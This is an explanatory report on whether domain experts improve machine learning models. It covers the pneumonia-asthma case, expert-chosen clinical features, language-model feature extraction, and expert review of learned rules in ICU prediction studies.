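# Human-in-the-loop machine learning: does expert participation improve transparency, trust and prediction?

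## What does it mean for an expert to take part in building a model?

Human-in-the-loop machine learning means building predictive models with contributions from people as well as data. This report is mostly about domain experts, such as physicians, engineers or historians, who know the field a model is about but may not know machine learning. Experts participate when they contribute anything that changes how developers build, train or revise a model. Advocates claim that this participation improves a model's predictions, makes the model easier to understand and increases people's trust in it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and weighing that evidence requires some understanding of how developers build and test models.

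### Training and testing

A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns an estimate of something nobody knows yet. Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients with pneumonia are likely to die, so that it can admit them and treat the others at home. It starts with past patients and whether they survived. The nine patients below are invented.

| Patient | Used for | Age | Breaths per minute | Asthma | Died | Model's estimate of risk |
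|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | training | 34 | 18 | no | no | |
| B | training | 81 | 36 | no | yes | |
| C | training | 67 | 24 | yes | no | |
| D | training | 88 | 32 | no | yes | |
| E | testing | 45 | 20 | no | no | 4% |
| F | testing | 79 | 34 | no | yes | 40% |
| G | testing | 72 | 30 | no | no | 25% |
| H | testing | 58 | 22 | no | yes | 12% |
| I | testing | 30 | 18 | yes | no | 2% |

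Age, breathing rate and asthma are features, the inputs from which the model predicts. Whether the patient died is the label, the correct answer for each example. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its estimates fit the labels of patients A to D. Logistic regression, an old and simple method, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A flexible enough model can match its training patients perfectly by fitting even their quirks, so developers evaluate it on a test set of other patients held back from training.

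The most common score is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case (here, a patient who died) above a random negative one. F and H died, while E, G and I survived, which makes six pairs of one death and one survivor. The model gives the patient who died the higher risk in every pair except H and G, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

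The F1 score, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold a doctor sets between high and low risk. If the threshold is 10%, the model flags F, G and H as high risk. Two of those three died, and no other patient did, so precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.8. Raising the threshold to 20% doesn't change the model, but it now flags only F and G, so precision and recall both drop to 1/2 and F1 falls to 0.5.

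A test set from the same hospital as the training data reflects that hospital's practices, so an external test set, with data from a different site or population, is a harder test. In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict when children could come off ventilators. They trained a model on 80% of the data from one intensive care unit and tested it on the other 20%, where its AUC was 0.817. The model, which no clinician had yet altered, scored 0.791 on children from a unit in a second hospital.

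### Where an expert can enter

Maadi, Akbarzadeh Khorshidi and Aickelin (2021), in *A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning*, place human contributions at three stages: preparing data, modelling, and evaluating and refining the result. This division is a little coarse, and a series of pneumonia studies led from the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s and 2000s shows in more detail the separate points at which experts can take part.

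Someone has to define the problem, including what the label stands for. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, predicted death in hospital. In a later study of other patients, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) widened the target to include severe complications and certain emergency admissions to intensive care. Of the 79 test patients who had a dire outcome, 57% had one that did not include death. If the label had covered only death, those patients would have counted as successes.

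Experts can also choose the features. For the 1997 study, clinicians picked 46 of more than 250 recorded variables and divided continuous measurements, such as sodium level, into ranges that were meaningful to doctors. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used data from the same patients and found that a newer kind of model had an AUC about 0.01 lower with the doctors' ranges than with the raw numbers.

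The pneumonia project didn't need experts to label its data, because the hospital record already showed who had died. In other projects, the correct answer is a matter of judgement. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, mention a project in which experts analysed ventilator patients' breathing waveforms to provide the correct answers for testing an algorithm.

Once a model exists, experts can review its rules, each of which picks out a subgroup of cases by a condition on one or more features. They can also correct the model's reasons as well as its answers, which researchers call explanatory interactive learning. Finally, they can judge its results, and their standards may differ sharply from an engineer's. The Pittsburgh clinicians wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among patients a model classified as low risk. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use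 of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, built a series of rule sets with steadily heavier penalties for classifying a patient as low risk who then died. With equal penalties for both kinds of error, the rules classified about 90% of the test patients correctly, but almost 10% of those they classified as low risk died. With a penalty thirty times as heavy, the rules met the clinicians' standard but classified only 35% of patients as low risk. Their overall accuracy was 45%, so choosing by accuracy would have favored the equal-penalty rules, which the clinicians could not use.

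### Who controls the process

An expert can label X-rays for a model under different arrangements. In *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023) classify these by who controls the learning. In active learning, the system chooses which unlabelled cases a person should label next, typically those where its own estimate is least certain. A radiologist might label only the images the program picked, even if she thought others were more instructive. In machine teaching, the domain expert decides what to teach and in what order, for instance by splitting a task into simpler parts.

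Interactive machine learning lies between the two. *Interactive Training* (2025) describes it as feedback beyond labels, such as correcting a prediction or adjusting an input. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, speak of shared control.

The boundaries between categories are loose, and *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) argues that asking who makes each choice is more informative than putting a whole application in one category. The review also warns that when an algorithm draws extra conclusions from a teacher's choice of examples, the benefit can vanish if the person does not teach the way the algorithm assumes.

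Taking part in building a model is different from using a finished model's advice. Natarajan and colleagues imagine a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee pain. A system points out the diabetes, and the physician either changes the prescription or keeps it because the pain is acute. They prefer to call this arrangement "AI-in-the-loop" because the physician is in charge and the software assists her. Their distinction depends on who makes the decision, whereas participation depends on whether the person changes the model. A doctor who repeatedly overrides a model has taken no part in building it unless someone uses those overrides to train it. *Humanwashing* (2026) accepts that a person who gives feedback to a learning system is in a genuine loop, but points out that such loops are not there to provide oversight. The fact that doctors helped to train a model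 therefore does not mean that anyone supervises it now.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The most familiar argument for expert participation comes from the 1997 pneumonia data. The records covered 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, and the researchers used 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. To find patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, they tried eight kinds of model, including neural networks, whose many internal weights are hard for a person to interpret, and a program that produced readable rules. A typical rule classed a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 as low risk.

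One night the rule program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist on the project, recalled this two decades later in a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), and remarked that nobody needs medical training to question the rule. The team took it to the project's doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals admit them at once, often straight to intensive care, and treat them aggressively. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

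So the rule described the records correctly but was dangerous as a guide to who could go home. Asthmatic patients had a low death rate because of the care they received, and the model might have led a hospital to withhold that care.

The researchers already knew that their data had a weakness of this general kind. Cooper and colleagues stated in 1997 that, because their database held only inpatients, they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The doctors knew that this assumption failed for asthmatic patients, and why. More data from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because further asthmatic patients would have confirmed the pattern. Better labels would not have revealed it either, because the patients had survived and every label was right. In an active learning system, the doctors would only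 have answered questions about labels, so they would have had no occasion to mention intensive care.

The team decided against using the neural networks on patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that they could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar problems that nobody could see. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive care, and a network had learned that pregnancy was protective. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but a person could find the asthma weight in the model and change it from negative to zero or positive.

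The sacrifice of accuracy for safety looks smaller than accounts of the case usually suggest. Caruana and colleagues give AUCs of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one pneumonia dataset, and a gap of about 0.02 on the other. The wide gap matches Cooper and colleagues' 2005 results, in which logistic regression did strangely worse with 1,601 training patients (0.774) than with 800 (0.829). In the same study, the readable rules reached 0.851, which was not statistically significantly different from the best network's 0.863. In the 1997 comparison, all eight models had error rates within one percentage point of each other.

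The explanation itself is also somewhat uncertain. The 2015 paper presents the intensive care story as fact, whereas in the 2017 account the doctors say "probably". They were reasoning from how hospitals treat asthma, as one wants experts to do, but their conclusion is still an inference.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the data with a generalised additive model, a type that keeps the effect of each feature separate. Its form is

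g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death and g converts it to log odds, a scale on which effects add up. β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features acting together. A doctor can look at every curve. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern was visible in the model, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. In the 2017 account, Caruana adds heart disease to these. He believes the old neural network had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, but the rule program had produced no rules about them, so the 1990s team never found out and experts had no chance to object.

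A person can easily delete or redraw the asthma curve in such a model, but deciding where to redraw it is harder. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates an edit that gives asthmatic patients average risk, and acknowledges that this is conservative because their risk should arguably be above average. The doctors knew that the sign of the effect was wrong, but neither they nor the records could supply the right number, which would require data on asthmatic patients who did not receive the special care.

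Whether the original pattern is an error depends on the model's purpose. Caruana notes that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would benefit from keeping it, but a hospital deciding whom to admit must not keep it. A person has to define the problem, because no training algorithm can do so from the patient records.

### Who counts as an expert

Developers seem to consult experts about such definitions rather rarely. Díaz and Smith reviewed 112 publications on machine learning systems whose titles mentioned experts or non-experts, and recorded the stages of development in which these people took part. Experts helped with data collection in 44 cases, often by labelling, and evaluated a system in 26. They helped choose variables in 4 cases and formulate the problem in 4. Experts worked on more than one phase in only 18 papers.

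The word "expert" was often vague. Of the 112 publications Díaz and Smith reviewed, 51 gave no explicit criteria for it, and in 29 of those the reviewers could not infer an obvious definition either. Where they could find a basis, it was usually a profession, a qualification or years of work. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Díaz and Smith searched only titles, and they call their findings a snapshot rather than a full account of the field. Still, one would expect papers that mention expertise in their titles to define it more carefully than most. The omission makes results hard to compare. If expert labels fail to improve a model, the reader needs to know whether they came from specialists with twenty years of practice or from students.

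### What would count as evidence

The asthma case shows that an expert can catch a serious fault, but not how often this happens or whether expert participation improves models on average. To measure the average effect, developers need to train the same kind of model on the same data with and without the expert's contribution, then score both versions on cases not used to train either. Digitale and colleagues used this design in their ventilator study, refitting one set of rules with and without ratings from 25 clinicians. Comparing the expert-assisted model with an older or simpler one would not isolate the expert's effect, because the algorithm may account for the difference.

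Even the right comparison can mislead if doctors treated the test patients the same way as the training patients. Correcting the asthma term would probably lower a model's AUC on the 1997 test set, since the asthmatic patients in that set had also received intensive care and mostly survived. An external test set helps to the extent that doctors treated its patients differently.

Transparency is how much people can find out about how a model works and how its developers built it. To test whether expert participation increases it, researchers would show people versions of the model with and without the expert's contribution and measure how well they could work out what each version does. The asthma case is weak evidence that participation increases transparency, although people often cite it for this. The rules and curves were readable before any doctor commented on them, so transparency made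 participation possible in that case.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a model, which researchers measure with questionnaires or by observing what people do. An experiment on trust lets some people contribute to a model and others not, then compares how much each group relies on it. More trust is not always better, because trust is warranted only when it matches how reliable the model is. A doctor impressed by the neural network's AUC, for example, would have trusted it too much with asthmatic patients. A study of trust therefore has to check whether contributors rely on the model more where it is right and less where it is wrong.

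## Do features chosen by experts improve prediction?

The clinicians in the 1997 pneumonia study discarded most of the recorded variables before training began. Whether this improves prediction depends largely on the number of patients in the training data. An algorithm can identify the variables that matter if it has data on a great many patients, but with few it will fit chance patterns as if they were real.

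Suppose a hospital has 147 patients and 1,000 measurements of each, none of which is related to recovery. About 50 of the measurements will still appear related to it at the usual 5% significance level. A model that relies on those 50 will fit its training patients well but predict badly for everyone else. A specialist who says that only ten measurements could plausibly matter removes most of these chance correlations in advance. However, she may also exclude an important measurement, which the model then can't use.

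Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna (2024), in *Medical-informed machine learning*, reviewed earlier attempts to build medical knowledge into models. They argue that it improves accuracy most when features must be extracted from images or free text, or when there are thousands of features and few patients, as in genetics. They expect little benefit in a small table of well-chosen measurements, and their own experiment supported this. They predicted diabetes in 768 women from eight features, then dropped one, skin thickness, because medical knowledge linked it to diabetes only through obesity. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on diabetic and healthy women, rose from 0.743 to 0.752, but the change was not statistically significant.

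They also replaced three features with a single established index of insulin sensitivity:

index = 0.222 − 0.00333 × BMI − 0.0000779 × insulin − 0.000422 × age

BMI is body mass index, and the insulin level comes from a blood test two hours after a sugary drink. Balanced accuracy was 0.701 before the change and 0.702 after it, even though the index ranked as the second most important feature in the new model, behind only blood sugar. A feature can matter a great deal to a model without making it more accurate. In this case, accuracy barely changed because the index contains no information beyond the three values it combines.

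Medical knowledge was more useful when the researchers had less data. On random samples of 200 women, a neural network alone performed markedly worse than it had with more data, while a network combined with two rules from diabetes guidelines performed about as well as before. The researchers added this knowledge as rules rather than features, but it presumably helped for the same reason.

### Turning a concept into a feature

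Researchers at Stanford University tested expert features under conditions that ought to favour them, with few patients and much of the information in free text. They used the records of 147 men with prostate cancer to try to predict whose cancer would return within five years. The baseline features came from structured data in the records, while the details of each tumour were in clinical notes and biopsy reports. In a prostate biopsy, a doctor takes thin cores of tissue from different regions of the gland, and a pathologist describes how much of each core is cancer and how aggressive it looks. Pathologists grade aggressiveness by Gleason pattern, from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst.

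The clinicians started from concepts relevant to recurrence, such as tumour volume. A biopsy doesn't measure volume directly, but a large tumour usually appears in more regions than a small one, so the share of sampled regions with cancer is a reasonable stand-in. A man with cancer in 5 of 14 regions would score 36%. The clinicians also recorded the grade of each core and the percentage of its cancer that was pattern 4 or 5.

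They then read each patient's reports and filled in the values by hand, which sometimes took more than copying. For example, if a pathologist had given the length of cancer in a core in millimetres, someone had to convert it to a percentage of the core. The team calls the whole procedure clinician feature generation. It requires two separate skills, knowing what to look for and reading it correctly from the notes.

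A logistic regression model with only the baseline features had a mean AUC of 0.691. Adding the clinicians' features raised it to 0.771 for the same patients.

The researchers also tried 14 automatic ways of turning the text into numbers. The simplest counted words and short phrases. Others used language models to represent the meaning of a passage as a long series of numbers. These models included BERT, released in 2018, its relatives, and newer models from OpenAI and Mistral. The researchers also trained the Mistral model further on 16,872 pathology reports from other patients. None of the methods improved on the baseline. They can produce hundreds or thousands of numbers per patient, and even after the researchers compressed these, 147 patients were too few to determine which numbers matter. The researchers suggest that such methods might do better on a larger dataset, and they are probably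 right. In an earlier Stanford analysis, the gap between clinicians' features and automatic ones was narrower, with mean AUCs of 0.80 and 0.74.

Only 11 of the 147 men relapsed, so all these figures are based on very few events. If a model ranks everyone together, its AUC depends on comparing each of those 11 with each of the other 136, so each man who relapsed accounts for one eleventh of the AUC, or 0.091. The clinicians' features raised the AUC by 0.080. Moving just one of these 11 men from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change it by more than that.

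The researchers trained on two thirds of the patients, tested on the remaining third, rotated the thirds, and repeated the procedure with 50 different random divisions. This reduces the effect of any one division, but every repetition reuses the same 11 relapses, so the results still depend on which patients happened to be in the study. The researchers did not run formal significance tests on the differences, arguing that such tests are unreliable in small samples. An improvement from the clinicians' features makes medical sense, but its size is very uncertain.

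### Where expert features added little

Intensive care records offer nearly the opposite conditions, with thousands of patients and measurements already in columns. Roe, Jawa and colleagues (2020), in *Feature engineering with clinical expert knowledge*, used 7,777 admissions to one American hospital to predict which patients with severe asthma would die there. They began by looking for patterns in which a laboratory result changed after a drug or a procedure, and scored each pattern by its mutual information with death:

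MI = Σ P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

Here x is whether the result rose, fell or stayed the same, and y is whether the patient died. The score is zero if knowing x doesn't help to guess y. In an invented example from the paper, 25 of the 37 patients whose result stayed the same survived, but only 5 of the 32 whose result fell did. The score for this example is 0.115.

Three of the authors then reviewed 753 such patterns by hand and kept the 82 that were clinically relevant to asthma. Those 82 involved only 11 laboratory tests, compared with 42 in the comparison model. Using just the 11 tests made the models simpler and hardly changed their AUCs. In logistic regression, the number of nonzero weights fell from 1,058 to 614. These numbers are large because each test supplied five summary figures for each of 48 hours.

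| Laboratory tests in the model | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 8 by statistical ranking | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 11 chosen by clinicians | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Top 16 by statistical ranking | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| All 42 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The clinicians' 11 tests did better than the 16 that ranked highest statistically in all three kinds of model, so their choice looks better here than in the paper's summary, which describes a small difference in performance. The clinicians evidently knew which tests were informative, but their selection was unnecessary for a model with all 42 tests and more than 6,000 training cases.

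Roe and colleagues also argue that a statistical score cannot replace clinicians, because the clinicians considered only three of the ten highest-scoring drug patterns relevant to asthma, and none of the ten highest-scoring procedure patterns. But this comparison only measures how far the score agrees with clinicians, and agreement could be low because the clinicians were wrong. The AUCs are better evidence of whether clinical input improves prediction.

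The experts' contribution can be compared with the gain from variables that take little expertise to choose. Adding age, sex and ethnicity raised the AUC of logistic regression with all 42 tests from 0.64 to 0.73.

Many of the patients may not have had asthma, the disease for which the clinicians were choosing tests. Nearly half of them died, an extraordinary rate for asthma, and a patient could qualify by taking an asthma medicine, though doctors also prescribe such medicines for other lung diseases. The test patients also came from the same hospital as the training patients, so the experiment could not show whether the clinicians' features would hold up better at other hospitals, where one might expect medically sensible features to help.

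Whereas the asthma clinicians removed features, *Evaluation of the impact of expert knowledge* (Björneld, Hammar and colleagues, 2025) tested adding expert knowledge to a model's existing features. The researchers used health records to predict ventricular arrhythmia, a dangerous heart rhythm that some drugs can provoke by disturbing the heart's electrical cycle. Janusmed, a Swedish database for doctors, rates this risk for each drug, and an algorithm combines the ratings into a level from 0 to III for each patient. The study compared predictions made with and without Janusmed information in three versions of the data.

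| Version of the data | Best AUC without Janusmed | Best AUC with Janusmed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded events | 0.829 | 0.829 | 1.00 |
| Events with computer-generated features | 0.917 | 0.921 | 0.98 |
| One row of generated features per patient | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.80 |

The p-values come from comparing the average AUC across a standard set of models trained on each version, and none is close to significant. This is weaker evidence against expert knowledge than it seems, because an AUC of 0.998 leaves almost no room for improvement and some of the inputs were suspiciously close to the outcome. The feature most strongly correlated with the outcome was a diagnosis code for ventricular arrhythmia, the condition being predicted. If the code referred to an earlier episode, it was a legitimate predictor, though it left little for a drug score to add. If it referred to the episode being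 predicted, it gave away the outcome. In the first two versions, the best models also used the date on which the patient died or follow-up ended, which would not be known when making a real prediction.

The statistical test was also insensitive. It compared sets of AUCs from different algorithms and settings, and the AUCs within each set varied far more than a risk score was likely to change them. Generating new features from the recorded events raised the best AUC from 0.829 to 0.917, yet the difference between the two versions of the data was not significant on the same test (p = 0.85).

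Even with a cleaner design, the scores might have added little, because the records already listed the patients' drugs and a model with enough cases could learn which drugs were risky. The version without Janusmed also drew on expert knowledge. Björneld and colleagues generated their features with a program called aKDFE (automatic knowledge-driven feature engineering), whose recipes came from earlier health research projects.

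### Can language models choose the features?

In 2025 the Stanford team built SNOW, a group of language model agents that divide up the clinicians' work on the notes. The agents propose features, extract their values, check them, and combine them into summaries such as the highest grade in any region. No clinician tells them which features to use. For comparison, the team wrote detailed instructions for a language model to extract the clinicians' own list of features.

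| Features added to the baseline | Who chose them | Who read the notes | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.691 |
| Clinicians' features | clinicians | clinicians | 0.771 |
| Clinicians' features, extracted by a model | clinicians | language model | 0.732 |
| SNOW's features | language models | language models | 0.761 |

The language model given the clinicians' instructions scored 0.039 lower than the clinicians, but both worked from the same list of features, so the choice of features cannot explain the difference. Either the model misread some of the notes or the difference is due to chance. SNOW had agents to catch such misreadings, and its higher score may owe more to checking than to a better list. With only 11 relapses, none of these differences is reliable.

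A later version of the paper, under a new title, still has 147 prostate patients, but SNOW now scores 0.767 and the clinicians 0.762. This reverses their order, which suggests that a difference of this size means little. The first version presented SNOW as working without human intervention, while the later one counts five hours of oversight by clinicians.

The clinicians' influence also began before those five hours. The team had already worked through the notes by hand and based SNOW on that work. The agents chose what to extract without human input, but they followed a procedure that people had developed on these same patients.

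SNOW's list of features looks much like one a specialist would write. It includes the Gleason patterns in each of 14 regions, the percentage of each core that is cancer, and whether the cancer is on both sides of the gland. It also includes the percentage of cores with cancer, which the clinicians used as a stand-in for tumour volume, but has no equivalent of the clinicians' percentage of pattern 4 or 5. Doctors have written about these measures for decades and language models learn from what people have written, so SNOW is probably reproducing expert knowledge more than doing without it.

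*FeatEHR-LLM* (2026) describes a system that depends more visibly on prior knowledge. To protect privacy, the language model receives only a description of the dataset's structure and the prediction task, not patient records. Any medical knowledge reflected in the features it proposes has to come from its training or from the wording of that description.

The later Stanford paper also applied SNOW to 2,084 patients with a form of heart failure, without adjusting it for the new task. Its features gave an AUC of 0.851 for death within 30 days and 0.763 for death within a year, better than the baseline and the automatic text methods. This is much stronger evidence that the method can work beyond one small group of cancer patients. It doesn't show that SNOW matches experts, because reading so many records by hand was impractical, so there were no clinicians' features to compare. It also isn't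 an external test of the prostate model, because the disease and outcome are different.

Much of the other recent work is about reading notes, which language models have become good at. According to *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer*, a 2026 review, five models that converted prostate scan reports into structured data had average accuracies generally above 96%, although their scores varied by about 5% with the physician's writing style. *From assistance to autonomy*, another 2026 review, describes ClinNoteAgents, a team of agents that processed 3,544 notes from 2,065 patients, with accuracy above 90% for several vital signs. Kiermeyer, Lenfers and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract prognostic indicators from the notes of 2,708 lung cancer patients and 814 colon cancer patients. Few hospitals could spare clinicians to read that many records, so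 without a language model they would often get no features from the notes at all.

A hospital might instead skip feature engineering and ask a language model for the prediction. *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* reports a test of this with GPT-5 agents in patients after emergency aortic surgery. When the researchers restricted the inputs to 15 variables selected by a statistical method, a random forest had an AUC of 0.831 and the best GPT-5 arrangement had 0.812. The difference is small, but it suggests that choosing features well is still worthwhile even with a capable language model.

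To find out whether language models choose features as well as experts, researchers would need to extract both sets of features in the same way. For example, one model could extract the features on a clinicians' list and a model's list from the same notes, in a group with hundreds of relapses and an external test set. Until someone does that, the most reasonable conclusion is that a language model can probably draft a list about as useful as a specialist's for a common, well-studied disease. It should do worse on rare conditions because, as Sirocchi and colleagues point out, there is often little established knowledge about them.

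A current model will also miss things that nobody has written down. It might well flag the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death, because the case is famous. But its training data would not include the fact that staff on one ward order a certain blood test only when a patient already worries them. In that ward's records, an order for the test would predict death whatever the result, and a nurse who worked there could explain why.

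## What happens when experts review the rules a model has learned?

An expert who lists useful features in advance can mention only those she thinks of. If developers show her the patterns a model has found, she can also object to ones she would never have thought of, as the pneumonia doctors did with asthma. Expert-augmented machine learning makes such objections a routine step. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) introduced the method and used it to predict deaths in intensive care. Digitale and colleagues applied it in their 2025 study of children on ventilators.

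### How the method works

A gradient boosting algorithm first builds many shallow decision trees, each of which sorts patients by a few yes-or-no conditions. It adds the trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. One tree might split children by whether they are under 10, and then by whether they take fewer than 30 breaths a minute. Every path through a tree becomes a rule, so one rule from this tree is "under 10 and fewer than 30 breaths a minute".

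Gennatas and colleagues started with about 2,000 rules, far too many for clinicians to review. They cut these to 126 with LASSO, a form of regression that discards most of its inputs. It chooses the weights that minimise

Σᵢ L(yᵢ, c₀ + Σₖ cₖrᵢₖ) + λ Σₖ |cₖ|

Here rᵢₖ is 1 if patient i fits rule k and 0 otherwise, cₖ is the rule's weight, and L measures how far the prediction is from the patient's actual outcome yᵢ. The last term penalizes every weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A rule that reduces the error by less than it adds to the penalty gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out of the model.

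Experts then judge the subgroup that each surviving rule picks out. They see typical values for the subgroup beside those for all patients, and rate its risk relative to the average on a five-point scale. They do not see the patients' outcomes. The researchers rank the rules twice, once by the outcomes of the training patients who fit them and once by the experts' average rating. The difference between the two ranks, Δₖ, measures how far the experts disagree with the data. Dividing it by sₖ, the standard deviation of the experts' answers, gives more weight to rules on which the experts agree more closely with one another.

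One rule in the ventilator study picked out children who had been on a ventilator for 12 hours, were slightly less sedated than most, and had no recent note that they were unfit for a trial of breathing with minimal support. None of the training patients in this group came off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later, so the rule ranked 1st of 46, where 1st meant the lowest chance of success. Clinicians rated the group's chance at 1.75 on average, on a scale from 1 (much higher than other children's) to 5 (much lower), which ranked it 43rd. Dividing the difference in rank (1 − 43 = −42) by the standard deviation of 0.65 gives about −65.

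No other rule came close to that score. The next two had scores of nearly equal size, 37.7 and 36.7, although the ranks were 26 places apart for the first and only 15 for the second. The clinicians agreed more closely about the second rule, so its gap was divided by a smaller standard deviation (0.41, compared with 0.69 for the first).

The last step is to fit the weights again with ridge regression, which charges for the square of each weight and therefore shrinks weights without removing them. In the 2025 study the charge differs from rule to rule:

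Σᵢ L(yᵢ, c₀ + Σₖ cₖrᵢₖ) + λ Σₖ wₖcₖ², where wₖ = |Δₖ| / sₖ

The 12-hour rule has a wₖ of 65, so it keeps a large weight only if it greatly improves the fit. A rule with the same position in both rankings has a wₖ of 0 and is not penalized. Researchers call this the soft version of the method. In the hard version, they delete the most disputed rules and refit the others.

The original soft version relied less on how far the experts agreed with each other. Its penalty was

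wₖ = 1 + γ|Δₖ| / (sₖ + 4s_max)

where s_max is the largest standard deviation for any rule and γ sets how much disagreement matters. The denominator always lies between 4 and 5 times s_max, so the spread of answers can change the disagreement term by only about a fifth. In the 2025 version, halving the spread doubles the penalty.

### What disagreement revealed in the 2020 study

Gennatas and colleagues used the records of 24,508 intensive care patients treated at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. Fifteen clinicians rated the 126 rules. On the whole, the groups they rated as riskier did have higher death rates. The researchers then looked closely at the 12 rules with the widest disagreement.

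Some of these involved the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 for an unresponsive patient to 15 for a fully alert one. The clinicians considered a low score very dangerous, but it was less dangerous in the data because staff could not assess patients with a breathing tube, and the database gave all of them the lowest possible score. Among patients with a score below 8 and no tube, 28% died, compared with 19% of patients with a tube. The researchers found that the literature had largely ignored this coding, although thousands of papers had cited the database.

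Other disputed rules used the ratio of oxygen in a patient's blood to oxygen in the air supplied. The clinicians rated a high ratio as reassuring, which is medically correct, but the model had learned to use it as a sign that a patient was on a ventilator. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Two rules selected patients with a ratio above about 337 or 342. Because both cut-offs were just above the average, the rules selected only from patients with a real measurement, most of whom had a breathing tube. Among patients with a ratio above about 337, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without.

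The oxygen ratio was also the most important variable for predicting both deaths and the clinicians' ratings. If the researchers had asked only which variables mattered, the experts and the model would have appeared to agree.

In this study, the researchers used the experts' ratings to identify these rules, but explaining them took further work by people who knew the data. The researchers had to confirm the coma coding with the team that maintained the database and use a later release to work out which patients had a breathing tube. Rich Caruana and a colleague, Sarah Tan, pointed out the problem with the missing oxygen values.

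To measure the effect on prediction, the researchers trained models on 70% of the patients and deleted disputed rules in stages. Every deletion lowered the AUC on the remaining 30%. But deleting the most disputed rules raised the AUC both on the same patients after the maintainers had recoded many of the variables and on new patients treated from 2008 to 2012. When the researchers kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, the AUC fell on the new data as well.

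Models restricted to rules that the clinicians broadly accepted also needed only about 400 training patients to reach their best performance on the recoded data, compared with about 800 for models using all the rules. This advantage disappeared when the training and test patients both came from the recoded database. The ratings therefore helped only when the data differed between training and testing, and did not make up for scarce data alone, although expert knowledge seemed to do so with the prostate cancer features.

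All the patients came from one hospital, which switched to different record-keeping software in 2008. The test on later patients therefore reflects both the passage of time and a change in how staff recorded information. It does not test the model at another hospital.

Gennatas and colleagues also identified a practical problem with choosing how heavily to penalise disagreement. Developers normally make such choices by testing several settings on held-out patients. If there are enough of these patients and they come from the home hospital, the setting that performs best on them will always be the one that ignores the experts. Choosing a better one requires data from somewhere else, which developers often lack when they turn to experts for help.

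### Two children's intensive care units

Digitale and colleagues tested the method across two hospitals. Twelve senior doctors, seven doctors in specialist training, four nurses and two respiratory therapists rated 46 rules. They again mostly agreed with the data, and their average ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the rules' success rates. The researchers then built seven versions of the model that used the ratings.

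| Version | AUC on the home unit | AUC on the external unit |
|---|---|---|
| Original, all 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Disputed rules shrunk | 0.812 | 0.796 |
| 1 rule deleted | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| 3 rules deleted | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 5 rules deleted | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| 7 rules deleted | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| 10 rules deleted | 0.808 | 0.795 |
| 11 rules deleted | 0.808 | 0.796 |

The study's summary gives the result for three deletions, which did best of the seven versions on the external unit. Choosing a version after seeing the external scores makes a method look better than it is, since some version will always do well by chance, but the effect here is small. All seven versions beat the original on the external unit, by 0.005 on average and 0.007 at best. Three deletions also did best of the seven on the home unit, so a developer choosing among them without the external data would have made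 the same choice. But the original did better than all seven on the home unit, so that developer would have had no reason to use any of them.

The gain of 0.007 is very small, and Digitale and colleagues call it unlikely to matter clinically. The first deletion, of the 12-hour rule, raised the external AUC by 0.006, so the clinicians' opinions on the other 45 rules contributed little.

Even that gain may not be entirely due to the clinicians. The original model used LASSO weights, whereas all seven alternatives used ridge regression. None of the alternatives kept all 46 rules with an equal penalty on each. A version that did would have shown whether switching to ridge regression helps without expert input.

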